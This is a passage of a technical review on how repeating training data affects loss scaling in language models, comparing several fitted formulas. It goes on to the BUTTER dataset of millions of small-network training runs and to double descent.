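A formula may fit well and still lead to poor training choices. Lovelace and colleagues therefore took three combinations of unique data and compute, used each formula to find the split between parameters and epochs with the lowest predicted loss, and trained those models. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and the table converts it back to loss.

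| Unique tokens and compute | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
| | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |
| 500 million, 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 2.94 |
| | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 2.93 |
| | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 2.92 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
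| | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| | Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The penalty formula led to the best model each time. In the middle group, it beat the effective-data formula by only about 0.01 nats, but that is larger than the 0.002 difference when the winning configuration was rerun. The table also shows overfitting. On the same 500 million tokens, the model with 700 million parameters had a loss of 2.92 after five epochs and 3.02 after ten, despite twice the compute.

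These tests compare only three splits per budget, so the true optimum may lie elsewhere. They also use the final loss, so planning too many epochs might do less harm for a developer who keeps the best checkpoint.

### Weight decay changes the penalty

Weight decay is a form of regularization that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update. A common setting for language models is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with three stronger settings and fitted the one-constant penalty to each set of results.

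| Weight decay | Penalty constant P | P relative to the standard setting | Fitted floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 0.56 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 0.31 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 0.03 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by roughly 70 percent. It also raised the loss of compute-optimal single-epoch runs at every budget, so the higher setting helps only when data repeats enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the break-even point under the fitted formula is about 3.2 × 10^18 operations.

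They checked this by training the model with the lowest predicted loss for each setting. On 250 million unique tokens, increasing compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^19 operations lowered the loss by only 0.01 nats with standard weight decay, from 3.15 to 3.14. With strong weight decay, the same increase lowered the loss by 0.12 nats, from 3.13 to 3.01.

In the standard setting, the formula's predicted optimum was also not the best choice at 10^19 operations. It was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, and its loss was slightly higher than that of a 700-million-parameter model trained for five epochs with half the compute. The prediction was a long extrapolation, since the larger model was six times the size of any in the repeated runs used for the fit.

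### What a repeated token is worth

The usefulness of a second epoch can be judged against stopping after one epoch, if no more text is available, or against training on fresh tokens, if more is available. Chai and Xiong measured both. Their main grid has 175 runs, covering five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters without embeddings, seven ratios of tokens to parameters from 5 to 300, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

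For the comparison with stopping, they looked up how many fresh tokens a model of the same size would need to reach the loss of the repeated run. If that number is U_eq, the average value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, and 0 means that they added nothing. With two epochs, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every ratio of tokens to parameters. With eight epochs, it was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or lower at 5 tokens per parameter.

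For the comparison with fresh data, they subtracted the loss of a model trained once on D fresh tokens from the loss of the repeated run. Both runs use the same model size and compute. Across the grid, this excess loss followed

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

N includes embeddings here. Loss is in bits per byte of text, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If a token averages four bytes, 0.01 bits per byte is a little under 0.03 nats per token. The variable z is the same combination that appears in the one-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, although Chai and Xiong used a different optimizer, different text and no weight decay.

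For a model with 300 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, N/U is 0.3, and the formula gives:

| Epochs | z | Excess loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 0.10 |

The 0.018 at four epochs is the disadvantage compared with training on 4 billion fresh tokens. It doesn't mean that stopping after one epoch would have produced a better model.

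The formula also explains why Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on unique data. When D is fixed, more epochs mean less unique data, so z grows as R × (R − 1). At 20 tokens per parameter, ignoring embeddings, z is 0.6 for four epochs and 12 for sixteen. The excess loss rises from about 0.01 to 0.29 bits per byte.

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. Their measurements follow

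R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

with N excluding embeddings. This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. D itself depends on the number of epochs, so for a fixed dataset one has to solve for R. With 300 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the solution is about 5.4 epochs.

Tian Qin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They estimated that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They calculated this value from a fitted formula, whereas Chai and Xiong read it from measured one-epoch curves. Where such a curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte in the fitted loss greatly changes the implied number of tokens. Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay for each run, so the use of a fitted formula may not explain the whole disagreement.

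### Why larger models can look more or less tolerant

Earlier studies disagreed about whether repeating data harms larger models more. Chai and Xiong showed that the answer depends on what an experiment holds fixed as the models grow.

| Held fixed | Model sizes | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| U, at 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | The best number of epochs falls from 15.3 to 3.6 |
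| U/N, at 2.5 | 23 million to 1.2 billion | The best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| D/N, at 20, with half the tokens from a subset shown eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | The excess loss falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

In the first design, z rises in proportion to the model size, so large models overfit sooner. In the other two, the unique data grows with the model, which keeps N/U constant when N excludes embeddings. But z counts embeddings, which make up a smaller share of larger models, so z falls slightly as models grow and larger models overfit slightly less. A developer who finds the best number of epochs on a small model can therefore reuse it for a larger one only if the dataset grows as well.

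Besides N, U and R, the loss depends on the order of the data and the kind of text. Going through each part of the dataset several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. With U/N at 2.5, twelve epochs on web text still gave a lower loss than one at every model size, but twelve epochs on GitHub code gave a loss 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher than one. Chai and Xiong found that sources with more predictable tokens, such as code, generally tolerate less repetition. By contrast, Lovelace and colleagues found that P changed by only 5 percent when they switched to a more strictly filtered version of their web text.

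### A bounded formula for undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting

Bryant and Liu combine model size, unique data and training length in a formula that keeps the loss between the irreducible loss E and L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The first term of h represents undercapacity, or too few parameters. The second represents undertraining and shrinks with every token processed, repeated or not. The third represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks as unique data increases. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, and the formula behaves like the Chinchilla law plus an overfitting term. When h is very large, the loss approaches L₀. For a classifier with K classes, L₀ is ln K, so only the other eight constants have to be fitted.

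They tested the formula on four experiments of their own, all with heavy repetition.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Unique data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Fully connected | 13,000 to 74 million | 10 to 60,000 images |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | Convolutional | 84,000 to 7.5 million | 500 to 50,000 images |
| Darcy flow, fluid pressure in porous material | Fourier neural operator | 90,000 to 3.2 million | 10 to 9,000 simulations |
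| TinyStories, simple children's stories | Transformer | 344,000 to 28.8 million | 10,000 to 500 million tokens |

They also refitted it to five published sets of language-model runs: those of Hoffmann, Muennighoff, Porian and their colleagues, the Farseer grid, and a set by Samir Gadre and colleagues that goes up to about 640 tokens per parameter. Only Muennighoff's runs include repeated data. For each of the nine datasets, they held out about a tenth of the runs, once choosing those with the most compute and once those with the most unique data. They compared their formula with five others, including the Chinchilla, effective-data and Farseer formulas.

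The bounded formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. The errors below are root-mean-square differences in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.06 is an error of about 6 percent in the loss.

| Held-out runs | Bounded formula | Best other formula |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff, most compute | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| Muennighoff, most unique data | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| TinyStories, most compute | 0.183 | 0.079 (effective data) |
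| MNIST, most unique data | 0.137 | 0.124 (Chinchilla) |

It lost the tests in the last two rows. The MNIST gap is small, but on TinyStories its error was more than twice that of the effective-data formula, and the Chinchilla and Farseer formulas also had lower error. TinyStories is the only one of the four new experiments that uses language models.

The overfitting term doesn't depend on how long training lasts, so at a fixed N and U the predicted loss can't rise with more epochs. That is reasonable for the loss Bryant and Liu define, which is the lowest reached so far in a run. But according to their description of the data collection, they recorded that loss only for MNIST. In the other three experiments, they recorded the loss at the end of a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls to zero, and that loss can rise with longer training.

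A rise with model size, on the other hand, is part of the formula. With unlimited training, only the first and third terms of h remain. Setting their derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best model size for a fixed amount of unique data:

N_best = (αa × U^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ))

On MNIST, the measured loss is lowest at an intermediate network size. With all 60,000 training images, the best size is near 250,000 parameters, and larger networks do worse even at their best checkpoint. Each result averages ten random seeds, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The best size is only approximate, because the nearest sizes tested had about 118,000, 269,000 and 669,000 parameters. All of these networks also used the same learning rate and no weight decay. The fitted exponents imply that the best size grows as U^0.375, where U is the number of training images, so with ten times as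 many images the best network would be about 2.4 times as large.

The effect of model size on overfitting varies greatly between datasets. Doubling the model raises the overfitting term by 8 percent on MNIST (fitted γ = 0.11), 2 percent on TinyStories (γ = 0.03) and 73 percent in Muennighoff's runs (γ = 0.79).

### Does overfitting come from the data or the recipe?

If 60,000 images could never support more than about 250,000 parameters, the limit would be a property of the data. Kim and colleagues provide evidence against such a fixed limit in language models. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, without limiting compute. With standard weight decay, they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, and going from the smallest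 model to the largest lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats.

Then they also tuned the weight decay for each size. The best values were 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 3.2, up to 32 times the usual setting, and the best number of epochs doubled at every size. Now the loss fell with each increase in model size and followed

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, or about 140 times as many as the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest.

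For comparison, the constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to Muennighoff's runs imply a best size of roughly 220 million parameters for 200 million unique tokens. Comparing two different experiments can't show that weight decay accounts for the whole difference, but Kim's own experiment also suggests that it contributes. With the same four model sizes and the same data, the curve had a minimum under one recipe and fell steadily under the other. The falling curve was fitted with three constants to only four points, so its floor of 3.43 is an extrapolation. Kim and colleagues found that the floor varied by up to 0.02 between three random seeds.

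Weight decay lets a larger model make better use of the same text, but it can't supply information missing from that text, so scarce data still raises the loss however well the recipe is tuned. When Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with up to 1.6 billion tokens, their fits implied that the loss would approach about 1.9 with unlimited data and model size, which is about 1.5 nats below the floor of 3.43 for 200 million tokens.

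The two parts of the overfitting term, N^γ and U^−δ, have different causes. The evidence for a lasting dependence on U is strong, since every study finds that more unique data helps. The increase with N depends heavily on the training recipe. Weight decay alone changes P by a factor of 29 between its weakest and strongest settings, and the optimizer also matters. Chai and Xiong trained a small model on a fixed number of tokens and found that going from one epoch to 32 raised the loss by 0.75 bits per byte with the Muon optimizer and by 0.61 with the more common AdamW. A best model size measured under one fixed recipe is therefore a limit for that recipe and may not apply to other recipes on the same data.

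The MNIST result could have the same explanation, but nobody in these studies repeated that experiment with regularization tuned for each size.

### A theory of late overfitting

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, ask which part of the error grows late in training. They analyze a simplified model that passes its inputs through fixed random features and learns only how to weight them. Several such models train on the same data with different random features. If K models are averaged, the expected error at a given time is

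error = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/K

C_self is the expected squared error of one model. C_cross is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input, so it contains the errors the models share. C_self minus C_cross is the variance caused by each model's random features.

When the number of parameters equals the number of examples and the labels contain no noise, the variance eventually grows as the square root of training time, while the shared error stays bounded. Averaging K models divides the variance by K, so the ensemble can usually train longer before its error rises. If the number of parameters differs from the number of examples, this particular growth stops.

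Their experiments with real language models show a similar pattern. A transformer with 85 million parameters reached its lowest loss after 9 to 14 epochs on 10 to 100 million unique tokens. Ensembles of four models had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than a single model with the same total number of parameters, and they reached their minimum later. Kim and colleagues also found that ensembles help. They estimated that averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gives a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single regularized model would approach at unlimited size. The theory matches these results only qualitatively, because it leaves out feature learning and the optimizers used in practice.

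Yang and colleagues also found that, on 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters, but the larger models generally reached a lower minimum loss. They used no weight decay, so larger models can do better on a small dataset without strong regularization if training stops at the right time. The benefit was small, since their fit implies that a tenfold increase in model size lowers the part of the loss above the fitted floor by only about 5 percent.

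The best number of epochs also fell from 14 to 9 as the dataset grew. This conflicts with Chai and Xiong, whose experiments at a fixed U imply that the best number rises roughly as the square root of U/N. The number of updates may explain part of the conflict. One epoch on 10 million tokens took 76 updates in Yang's setup, so the model needed many epochs to learn what a single pass contained. Yang also kept the learning rate constant, whereas Chai and Xiong lowered it at the end of each planned run.

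### Conflicting advice on spending compute

The studies differ on whether extra compute should go into a larger model or more epochs when the dataset can't grow.

| Study | Advice for a fixed dataset | Important conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Increase both, epochs slightly faster | Formula can't describe rising loss |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Past some budget, use larger models and fewer epochs | Final loss, same weight decay at every size |
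| Chai and Xiong | Increase both about equally, then stop near the critical epoch count | No weight decay, at least 5 tokens per parameter |
| Bryant and Liu | Let model size level off and add epochs | Fixed recipe, lowest loss by definition |
| Kim and colleagues | Keep enlarging the model, then train ensembles | Weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned for each size |

Lovelace and colleagues traced their disagreement with Muennighoff to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's experiments instead of fitting them to their own runs. Hoffmann's constants explained 71 percent of the variance among Muennighoff's 29 single-epoch runs, and refitted ones explained 99 percent. The discount on excess parameters had partly made up for the poor fit. After the refit, the discount almost vanished, and the same formula favored larger models trained for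 fewer epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues' advice still differs from Chai and Xiong's. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, using 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Beyond that budget, any split of compute between parameters and epochs within the range of their grid raises the predicted loss. With the same number of unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues lowered the loss from 2.92 to 2.88 by doubling compute from 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 operations and moving from 700 million parameters to 2.2 billion. The larger model processed only 0.7 tokens per parameter, far below the minimum of 5 in Chai and Xiong's grid, and the two teams used different optimizers and weight decay. The results are therefore compatible, but the point where Chai and Xiong's fit stops improving may reflect the limits of their grid and training recipe.

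The choice of model size matters much less at smaller budgets. Chai and Xiong calculate that, at budgets up to the one with the lowest predicted loss, a developer who ignored the harm from repeating data would choose a model up to a fifth too small and increase the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

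## BUTTER: millions of small networks trained for thousands of epochs

The studies of repeated data in language models rely on a few hundred runs each, usually one per setting, and most of those runs last a few dozen epochs at most. Small networks take so little compute to train that researchers can do many more runs, each for many more epochs. BUTTER, a public dataset from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), records 11.2 million training runs totaling 40 billion epochs. It shows how test loss changes over thousands of epochs and how much it varies between repeats of the same run.

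### The networks, tasks and sweeps

Tripp and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, on 13 tasks from a public benchmark collection. In seven tasks the network assigns each example to a class, and in six it predicts a number. The tasks have between 240 and 105,908 examples. One is MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and the others are tables with 2 to 124 columns.

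BUTTER covers 483,000 settings, each a combination of task, network and training recipe. The networks have from 2^5 (32) to 2^27 (134 million) parameters, 14 depths from 2 to 20 layers, and eight shapes. The shape is how layer width changes from input to output. In one shape all layers are equally wide, in two they narrow linearly or exponentially, and in four the first layer is 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as wide as the rest. The eighth shape has equal widths plus shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.

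The runs form eight overlapping sweeps:

| Sweep | Settings | Usual repetitions | Epochs per run | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 38,800 | 30 | 3,000 | All tasks, shapes and depths, up to 34 million parameters |
| 300-epoch | 2,880 | 10 | 300 | Networks of 34 to 134 million parameters |
| 30,000-epoch | 22,900 | 10 | 30,000 | Longer training, up to 262,000 parameters |
| Learning rate | 59,500 | 20 | 3,000 | Four rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 |
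| Label noise | 102,000 | 30 | 3,000 | Up to 20 percent noise in the labels |
| Batch size | 15,900 | 10 | 3,000 | 32 to 1,024 examples per update |
| Regularization | 79,100 | 20 | 3,000 | Two kinds of penalty on large weights |
| Optimizer | 215,000 | 30 | 3,000 | Three optimizers, with several learning rates and batch sizes |

After every epoch, the software recorded 20 quantities, including training and test loss. The whole project took 11,000 CPU core-years and 72 GPU-years.

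Some public catalogue entries for the dataset still give the smaller numbers from its first release. *BUTTER*, the official data entry by Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, lists 178,000 settings, 3.55 million runs and 13.3 billion epochs. NREL's *BUTTER* entry in the US government's data catalogue repeats these figures. NREL's *BUTTER-E* entry, for a companion dataset on energy use, gives the later figure of 483,000 settings.

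The most similar datasets are benchmarks for architecture search, which let researchers test automatic methods of designing networks without training each candidate. NAS-Bench-101, for example, covers 423,000 image classifiers, but on only one task, with three repetitions and 108 epochs each. Such benchmarks are good for ranking designs, but BUTTER's longer runs also show what happens after a network starts to overfit.

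### Variation between repeated runs

Tripp and colleagues ran each setting about 24 times on average, with a different random seed each time. With only one run per setting, a difference in loss between two networks could come from their design or from chance. If each network's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.07 from chance alone. The difference between two 24-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.014, so a researcher can detect effects about five times smaller.

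Chance affects test loss most around the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough parameters, or has trained for just long enough, to fit its training examples almost perfectly. Tripp and colleagues measured the spread across repeated runs as the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, divided by the median. The spread is large around the threshold and small where test loss is lowest. Near the threshold, some runs learn faster than others, so their losses at the same epoch can differ widely. A single run there could easily give the wrong epoch for the lowest loss.

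Small networks generally vary more than large ones, and deep networks more than shallow ones. Tripp and colleagues suggest that the lottery ticket hypothesis may explain the effect of size, but they did not test this directly. According to this hypothesis, training succeeds when some part of the network happens to start with favorable weights, which is more likely in a network with more parts.

The spread comes from different data splits as well as different initial weights. Each repetition shuffles the examples, then uses 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. On the smallest task the test set has only 48 examples, so a run may have a low loss because it drew easy ones. The spread therefore overstates how much the loss would vary between seeds on a fixed split.

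### Size matters far more than shape

In the main sweep, the lowest test loss in each run was lower for larger networks, even well beyond the interpolation threshold. Larger networks also reached their lowest loss in fewer epochs. Both benefits shrink as networks grow.

Shape made almost no difference at a given number of parameters, which agrees with Kaplan's finding that the proportions of a transformer matter little. Depth had a mild effect. The best depth was usually between three and seven layers, with little difference inside that range, but very shallow networks did best on MNIST and deeper ones did best on a task called 201_pol. Deeper networks also tended to reach their lowest loss sooner. Networks performed well over a very wide range of width-to-depth ratios, but deep, narrow ones did worse, as did wide, shallow ones to a lesser extent.

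These patterns mostly held when Tripp and colleagues changed the training settings. The three optimizers produced similar dynamics, and batch size had only a weak effect on the lowest loss. Regularization reduced or eliminated overfitting in the networks they plotted, but it could raise the lowest loss when the penalty was heavy.

### When the lowest loss occurs

To summarize the course of training, Tripp and colleagues fitted formulas for three quantities: the epoch at which test loss is lowest, the loss at that epoch, and how steeply the loss approaches that minimum. They used networks with three hidden layers, in four shapes and on seven tasks, which cover fewer than 600 of the 38,800 settings in the main sweep. For each setting, they calculated the median test loss at every epoch, smoothed this curve over 101 epochs on most tasks, and located its lowest point.

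The first formula relates that epoch, R_min, to the number of parameters:

R_min^(−1/3) = m × ln N + b

Each task and shape has its own constants m and b. To see how the formula works, suppose that a network with 10,000 parameters reaches its lowest loss after 1,000 epochs and one with a million parameters after 125. The inverse cube roots are 0.10 and 0.20, so each tenfold increase in size adds 0.05:

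| Parameters | R_min^(−1/3) | Epoch of lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 296 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 125 |
| 10 million | 0.25 | 64 |

Increasing a network's size from 1,000 to 10,000 parameters reduces the number of epochs it needs to reach its lowest loss by 7,000, but increasing it from 1 million to 10 million reduces that number by only 61. Larger networks still need more compute to reach their lowest loss. From 10,000 to 10 million parameters, the arithmetic per epoch grows about 1,000-fold while the number of epochs falls only 16-fold, so total compute rises about 64-fold.

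In this invented example, the smallest network would reach its lowest loss long after a 3,000-epoch run ended. Tripp and colleagues therefore fitted the formula only to network sizes whose loss reached its minimum before epoch 2,900. At 100 parameters, the left side of the formula would be zero, so the loss would never start rising, however long training lasted.

This trend is in the same direction as the results of Yang and colleagues' experiments on language models, but the BUTTER runs can't show whether the inverse cube root also applies to language models.

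### A power law in the logarithm of size

The second formula gives the lowest loss, L_min:

ln(L_min/E) = c / [ln(N/N₀)]^p

E is the lowest loss a network of any size could reach, and N₀ is the smallest number of parameters that can learn the task. The constants c and p set the height and steepness of the curve. The formula relates the logarithm of the loss to the logarithm of N by a power law, so it differs substantially from the ordinary power law with a floor, L = E + A/N^α.

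Under the ordinary power law, each halving of the reducible loss requires increasing N by the same factor. Under the BUTTER formula, halving ln(L_min/E) requires multiplying ln(N/N₀) by 2^(1/p), which means squaring N/N₀ if p is 1. With N₀ = 10, a network that starts with 1,000 parameters has to grow 100-fold, to 100,000, for the first halving and another 10,000-fold, to 1 billion, for the second.

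The next table compares two invented curves. Both have a floor of 1.00, and they have the same values at 1,000 and 10,000 parameters. The BUTTER-type curve uses p = 1 and N₀ = 10.

| Parameters | Power law in N | Power law in ln(N/N₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 million | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 10 million | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 100 million | 1.07 | 1.22 |

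The first tenfold increase removes 41 percent of the reducible loss on both curves. Each further tenfold increase removes 41 percent of the remaining reducible loss on the ordinary power law curve, but the last one removes only 16 percent on the other curve.

The choice of formula also affects the estimated floor. If the right-hand column contains the true losses and a researcher fits an ordinary power law with a free floor to the first three, the curve passes exactly through all three, but its floor is 1.29 instead of 1.00. At a million parameters, the fit predicts a loss of 1.34, close to the true 1.32. At 100 million, it predicts 1.30, but the true loss is 1.22, which is below the estimated floor.

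Tripp and colleagues did not report testing their formula against an ordinary power law with a floor. They call the analysis preliminary and purely empirical. With four constants fitted to about 20 sizes per task and shape, both formulas might fit well. The BUTTER fits therefore show that a slowly flattening curve is consistent with the data, but they are weak evidence against the formulas researchers use for language models.

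### The final descent, and a check on other sweeps

The third formula concerns the last part of the descent. Tripp and colleagues found the first epoch at which the loss was within 10 percent of its minimum and measured the slope from there to the minimum on log-log axes:

slope = a₀ − l × [ln(N/N₁)]²

If the loss at epoch 100 is 10 percent higher than at epoch 1,000, the slope is −ln 1.1/ln 10, or about −0.04. If the loss falls by the same proportion between epochs 500 and 1,000, the slope is about −0.14. According to the formula, the slope is gentlest, at a₀, in networks with N₁ parameters and steeper in both smaller and larger ones. When the slope is gentle, a developer can stop training much earlier with little increase in loss. In the first example, stopping after a tenth of the epochs leaves the loss 10 percent higher.

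Tripp and colleagues fitted the first two formulas to the main sweep, then checked them against the 300-epoch and 30,000-epoch sweeps, which were not used in the fit. They did this for rectangular networks on one task, connect_4, which has 67,557 positions from the game Connect Four. The 300-epoch sweep includes networks up to four times as large as any in the main sweep. The 30,000-epoch sweep covers small networks that may not reach their lowest loss within 3,000 epochs.

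The researchers judged the predicted epochs and losses to be reasonably close to the measured ones. They plotted the comparison but gave no average error, so it is hard to compare with the forecasts for language models, where errors are often below 1 percent. A fourfold extrapolation in size is also modest for a formula fitted over a range of up to a millionfold. The same comparison on the other tasks in these sweeps would be a much stronger test, and the data for it are already public.

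### What the sweeps hold fixed

BUTTER covers many network sizes and training lengths, but it uses the same amount of training data for every run on a given task. For example, every MNIST run uses 56,000 training images. With U fixed, D rises in proportion to R, so the dataset can't show how much a new example helps compared with a repeated one. Comparing tasks of different sizes doesn't help much, because they also differ in difficulty, number of inputs and noise.

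The tasks are also far from language modeling. Most are small tables, where a network with a million parameters may have hundreds of parameters per training example, whereas a Chinchilla-optimal language model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. BUTTER is therefore useful for studying heavy overfitting but offers little evidence about training on abundant data.

Another problem is that the same test split is used to select the epoch and to measure its loss. The lowest of 3,000 measurements on one test set is partly due to chance, so it understates the loss on new examples. The bias should be greatest for the smallest test sets and noisy curves. It is smaller in the three fitted formulas, which use a smoothed median over many runs, because random dips in different runs rarely fall on the same epoch. A third set of examples, used only for the final score, would have removed the bias.

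The main sweep used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every network. In the separate learning-rate sweep, the best rates were generally near 0.001, and larger networks were more sensitive to the rate. High rates lowered the loss faster at first, but on MNIST and connect_4 they sometimes led to a worse minimum. The epochs and losses in the main sweep are therefore specific to its learning rate, and tuning the rate for each network might increase or reduce the benefit of size.

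### Large networks on MNIST

Large networks generally did better in BUTTER, which seems to conflict with Bryant and Liu's result on MNIST, where networks with about 250,000 parameters reached the lowest loss and larger ones did worse. Both experiments trained fully connected networks with one learning rate and no regularization, used training sets of nearly the same size, and recorded the lowest loss in each run.

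Part of the conflict may come from averaging. BUTTER's overall trend combines 13 tasks, eight shapes and 14 depths, which could hide a turning point on one task. Mixing depths could also raise the best size, because a deep network has narrower layers than a shallow one with the same number of parameters, and deep, narrow networks did poorly in BUTTER. Deep networks need more parameters to become wide enough than the shallow networks that work best on MNIST.

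For positive c and p, the formula's predicted loss only falls as N grows, so the fitted curve would smooth over a small rise at the largest sizes and can't show whether one occurs. Bryant and Liu's own fit implies that such a rise would be gradual.

The learning rate could explain a real difference between the experiments. Large networks are the most sensitive to it, so a low rate like BUTTER's might let them reach a better minimum before they overfit. One could test this with BUTTER's learning-rate sweep by plotting the lowest loss against size at each of the four rates, using rectangular networks of one depth on MNIST and about 20 repetitions per point. A turning point that appeared only at high rates would suggest that the training recipe causes it, while one at every rate would support Bryant and Liu's explanation.

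### Double descent by model size and by epoch

Tripp and colleagues also looked for double descent, in which test loss falls, rises, then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to about three decades before its revival in 2019 and shows that it also occurs in linear models.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated double descent in modern networks. In one experiment, the researchers trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15 percent of the training images wrong labels. They trained for up to 4,000 epochs, with the same optimizer and learning rate as BUTTER's main sweep. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, then fell again.

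Their explanation is that a network at the threshold can only just fit the training set, so there is effectively one solution, and forcing it to match a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A much larger network has many solutions that fit the data, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion.

Nakkiran and colleagues accounted for training time by defining effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They expect that test error may rise when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass this threshold during a single run. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again over the epochs. A medium-sized network that only just reaches the threshold shows a U-shaped test error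 curve, and a small one keeps improving.

Adding data moves the threshold toward larger networks, so for some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. This is a rare exception to the rule that more unique data helps, and it occurs when the model trains to completion with a fixed recipe.

BUTTER's finding that larger networks do better beyond the threshold is compatible with double descent by model size. The finding is based on the lowest loss in each run, and stopping there largely hides the peak that Nakkiran found in the loss after long training.

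### Recent work on the peak

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) examines whether the double descent peak comes from the data or from relying on one trained network. Cheng and Spiegel trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent random labels, using eight seeds per width. They also trained eight networks per width with random noise added to each update, so that each network moved through many sets of weights that explain the data, and averaged the predicted probabilities. This approximates a Bayesian prediction, which is a weighted average over all plausible networks. The average loss of the ordinary networks had the usual peak, but the loss of the averaged prediction had no pronounced peak.

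The contrast was even clearer when all labels were random. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, with a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, ordinary networks had a mean loss of 8.659 because each had become confident in patterns that didn't exist, while the averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303.

Cheng and Spiegel also averaged networks trained in the ordinary way. With 20 percent random labels, they had to average at least 32 networks to remove the rise in test error between two widths near the threshold. With fully random labels, averaging 16 was not enough to remove the corresponding rise in loss. Their results suggest that the peak occurs largely because each network is only one of many possible solutions that make different predictions. This fits BUTTER's finding that repeated runs differ most in the same region. BUTTER stores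 losses and other summary statistics but not predictions, so testing this on its networks would require retraining them.

The second descent doesn't always lead to a good model. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks that generate images by learning to remove noise. They used 512 to 8,192 photographs of faces, each with a fixed number of noisy copies, and trained for up to 2 million updates. The test loss fell again after its peak but leveled off above its first minimum, because the networks increasingly memorized the training images. In their simplified theory, the peak occurs where the number of parameters is proportional to the number of images times the number of noisy copies. Real systems are trained on each image with a thousand or more different samples of noise, so they would need enormous networks to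 get past the peak.

With early stopping, however, the large networks outperformed unregularized networks of any size. Urfin and colleagues worked in a very different domain from BUTTER's main sweep, but their results also show that extra parameters help if training stops in time.

### Why BUTTER found only hints

The main sweep contained hints of double descent by epoch in large networks, for example at a depth of eight layers. Tripp and colleagues designed three more sweeps partly to test whether larger networks, longer training or label noise would make it clearer. None of these sweeps produced strong evidence of it, and neither did regularization.

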